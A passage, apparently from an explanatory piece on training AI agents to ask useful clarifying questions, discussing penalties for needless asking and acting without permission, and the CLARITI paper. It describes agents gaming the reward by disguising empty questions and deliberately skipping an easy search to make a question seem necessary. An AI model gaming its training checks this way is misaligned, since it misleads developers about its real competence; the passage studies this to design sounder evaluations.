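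The objection is strong against a large penalty for each question. It is weaker against equal penalties for approved and unapproved mistakes, because an agent still benefits from asking a question that prevents a serious mistake. Either way, developers should penalise agents for failing to ask when they should, as well as for asking needlessly. They also need a separate penalty for acting without permission, since an agent trained only to avoid mistakes has no reason to ask when it is sure of the answer.

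An agent might also learn to disguise its empty questions, as with the question about retention concerns. A reward that depends on how a question sounds would encourage this. *Asking What Matters* (2026), the paper that introduced CLARITI, offers a partial defence. Its four requirements are in tension, so a simple trick that satisfies one tends to fail another.

An agent can fake a question's wording more easily than its effect. To test the effect, a developer can replay the task with a different reply, or with "I don't know", and see whether the result changes. An agent could still game this test by skipping an easy search so that it needs the engineer's answer. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of the training reward and use them only on the finished model. One simple check is to count how often the agent asks people who have already said that they don't know the answer and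 that the decision is the agent's.
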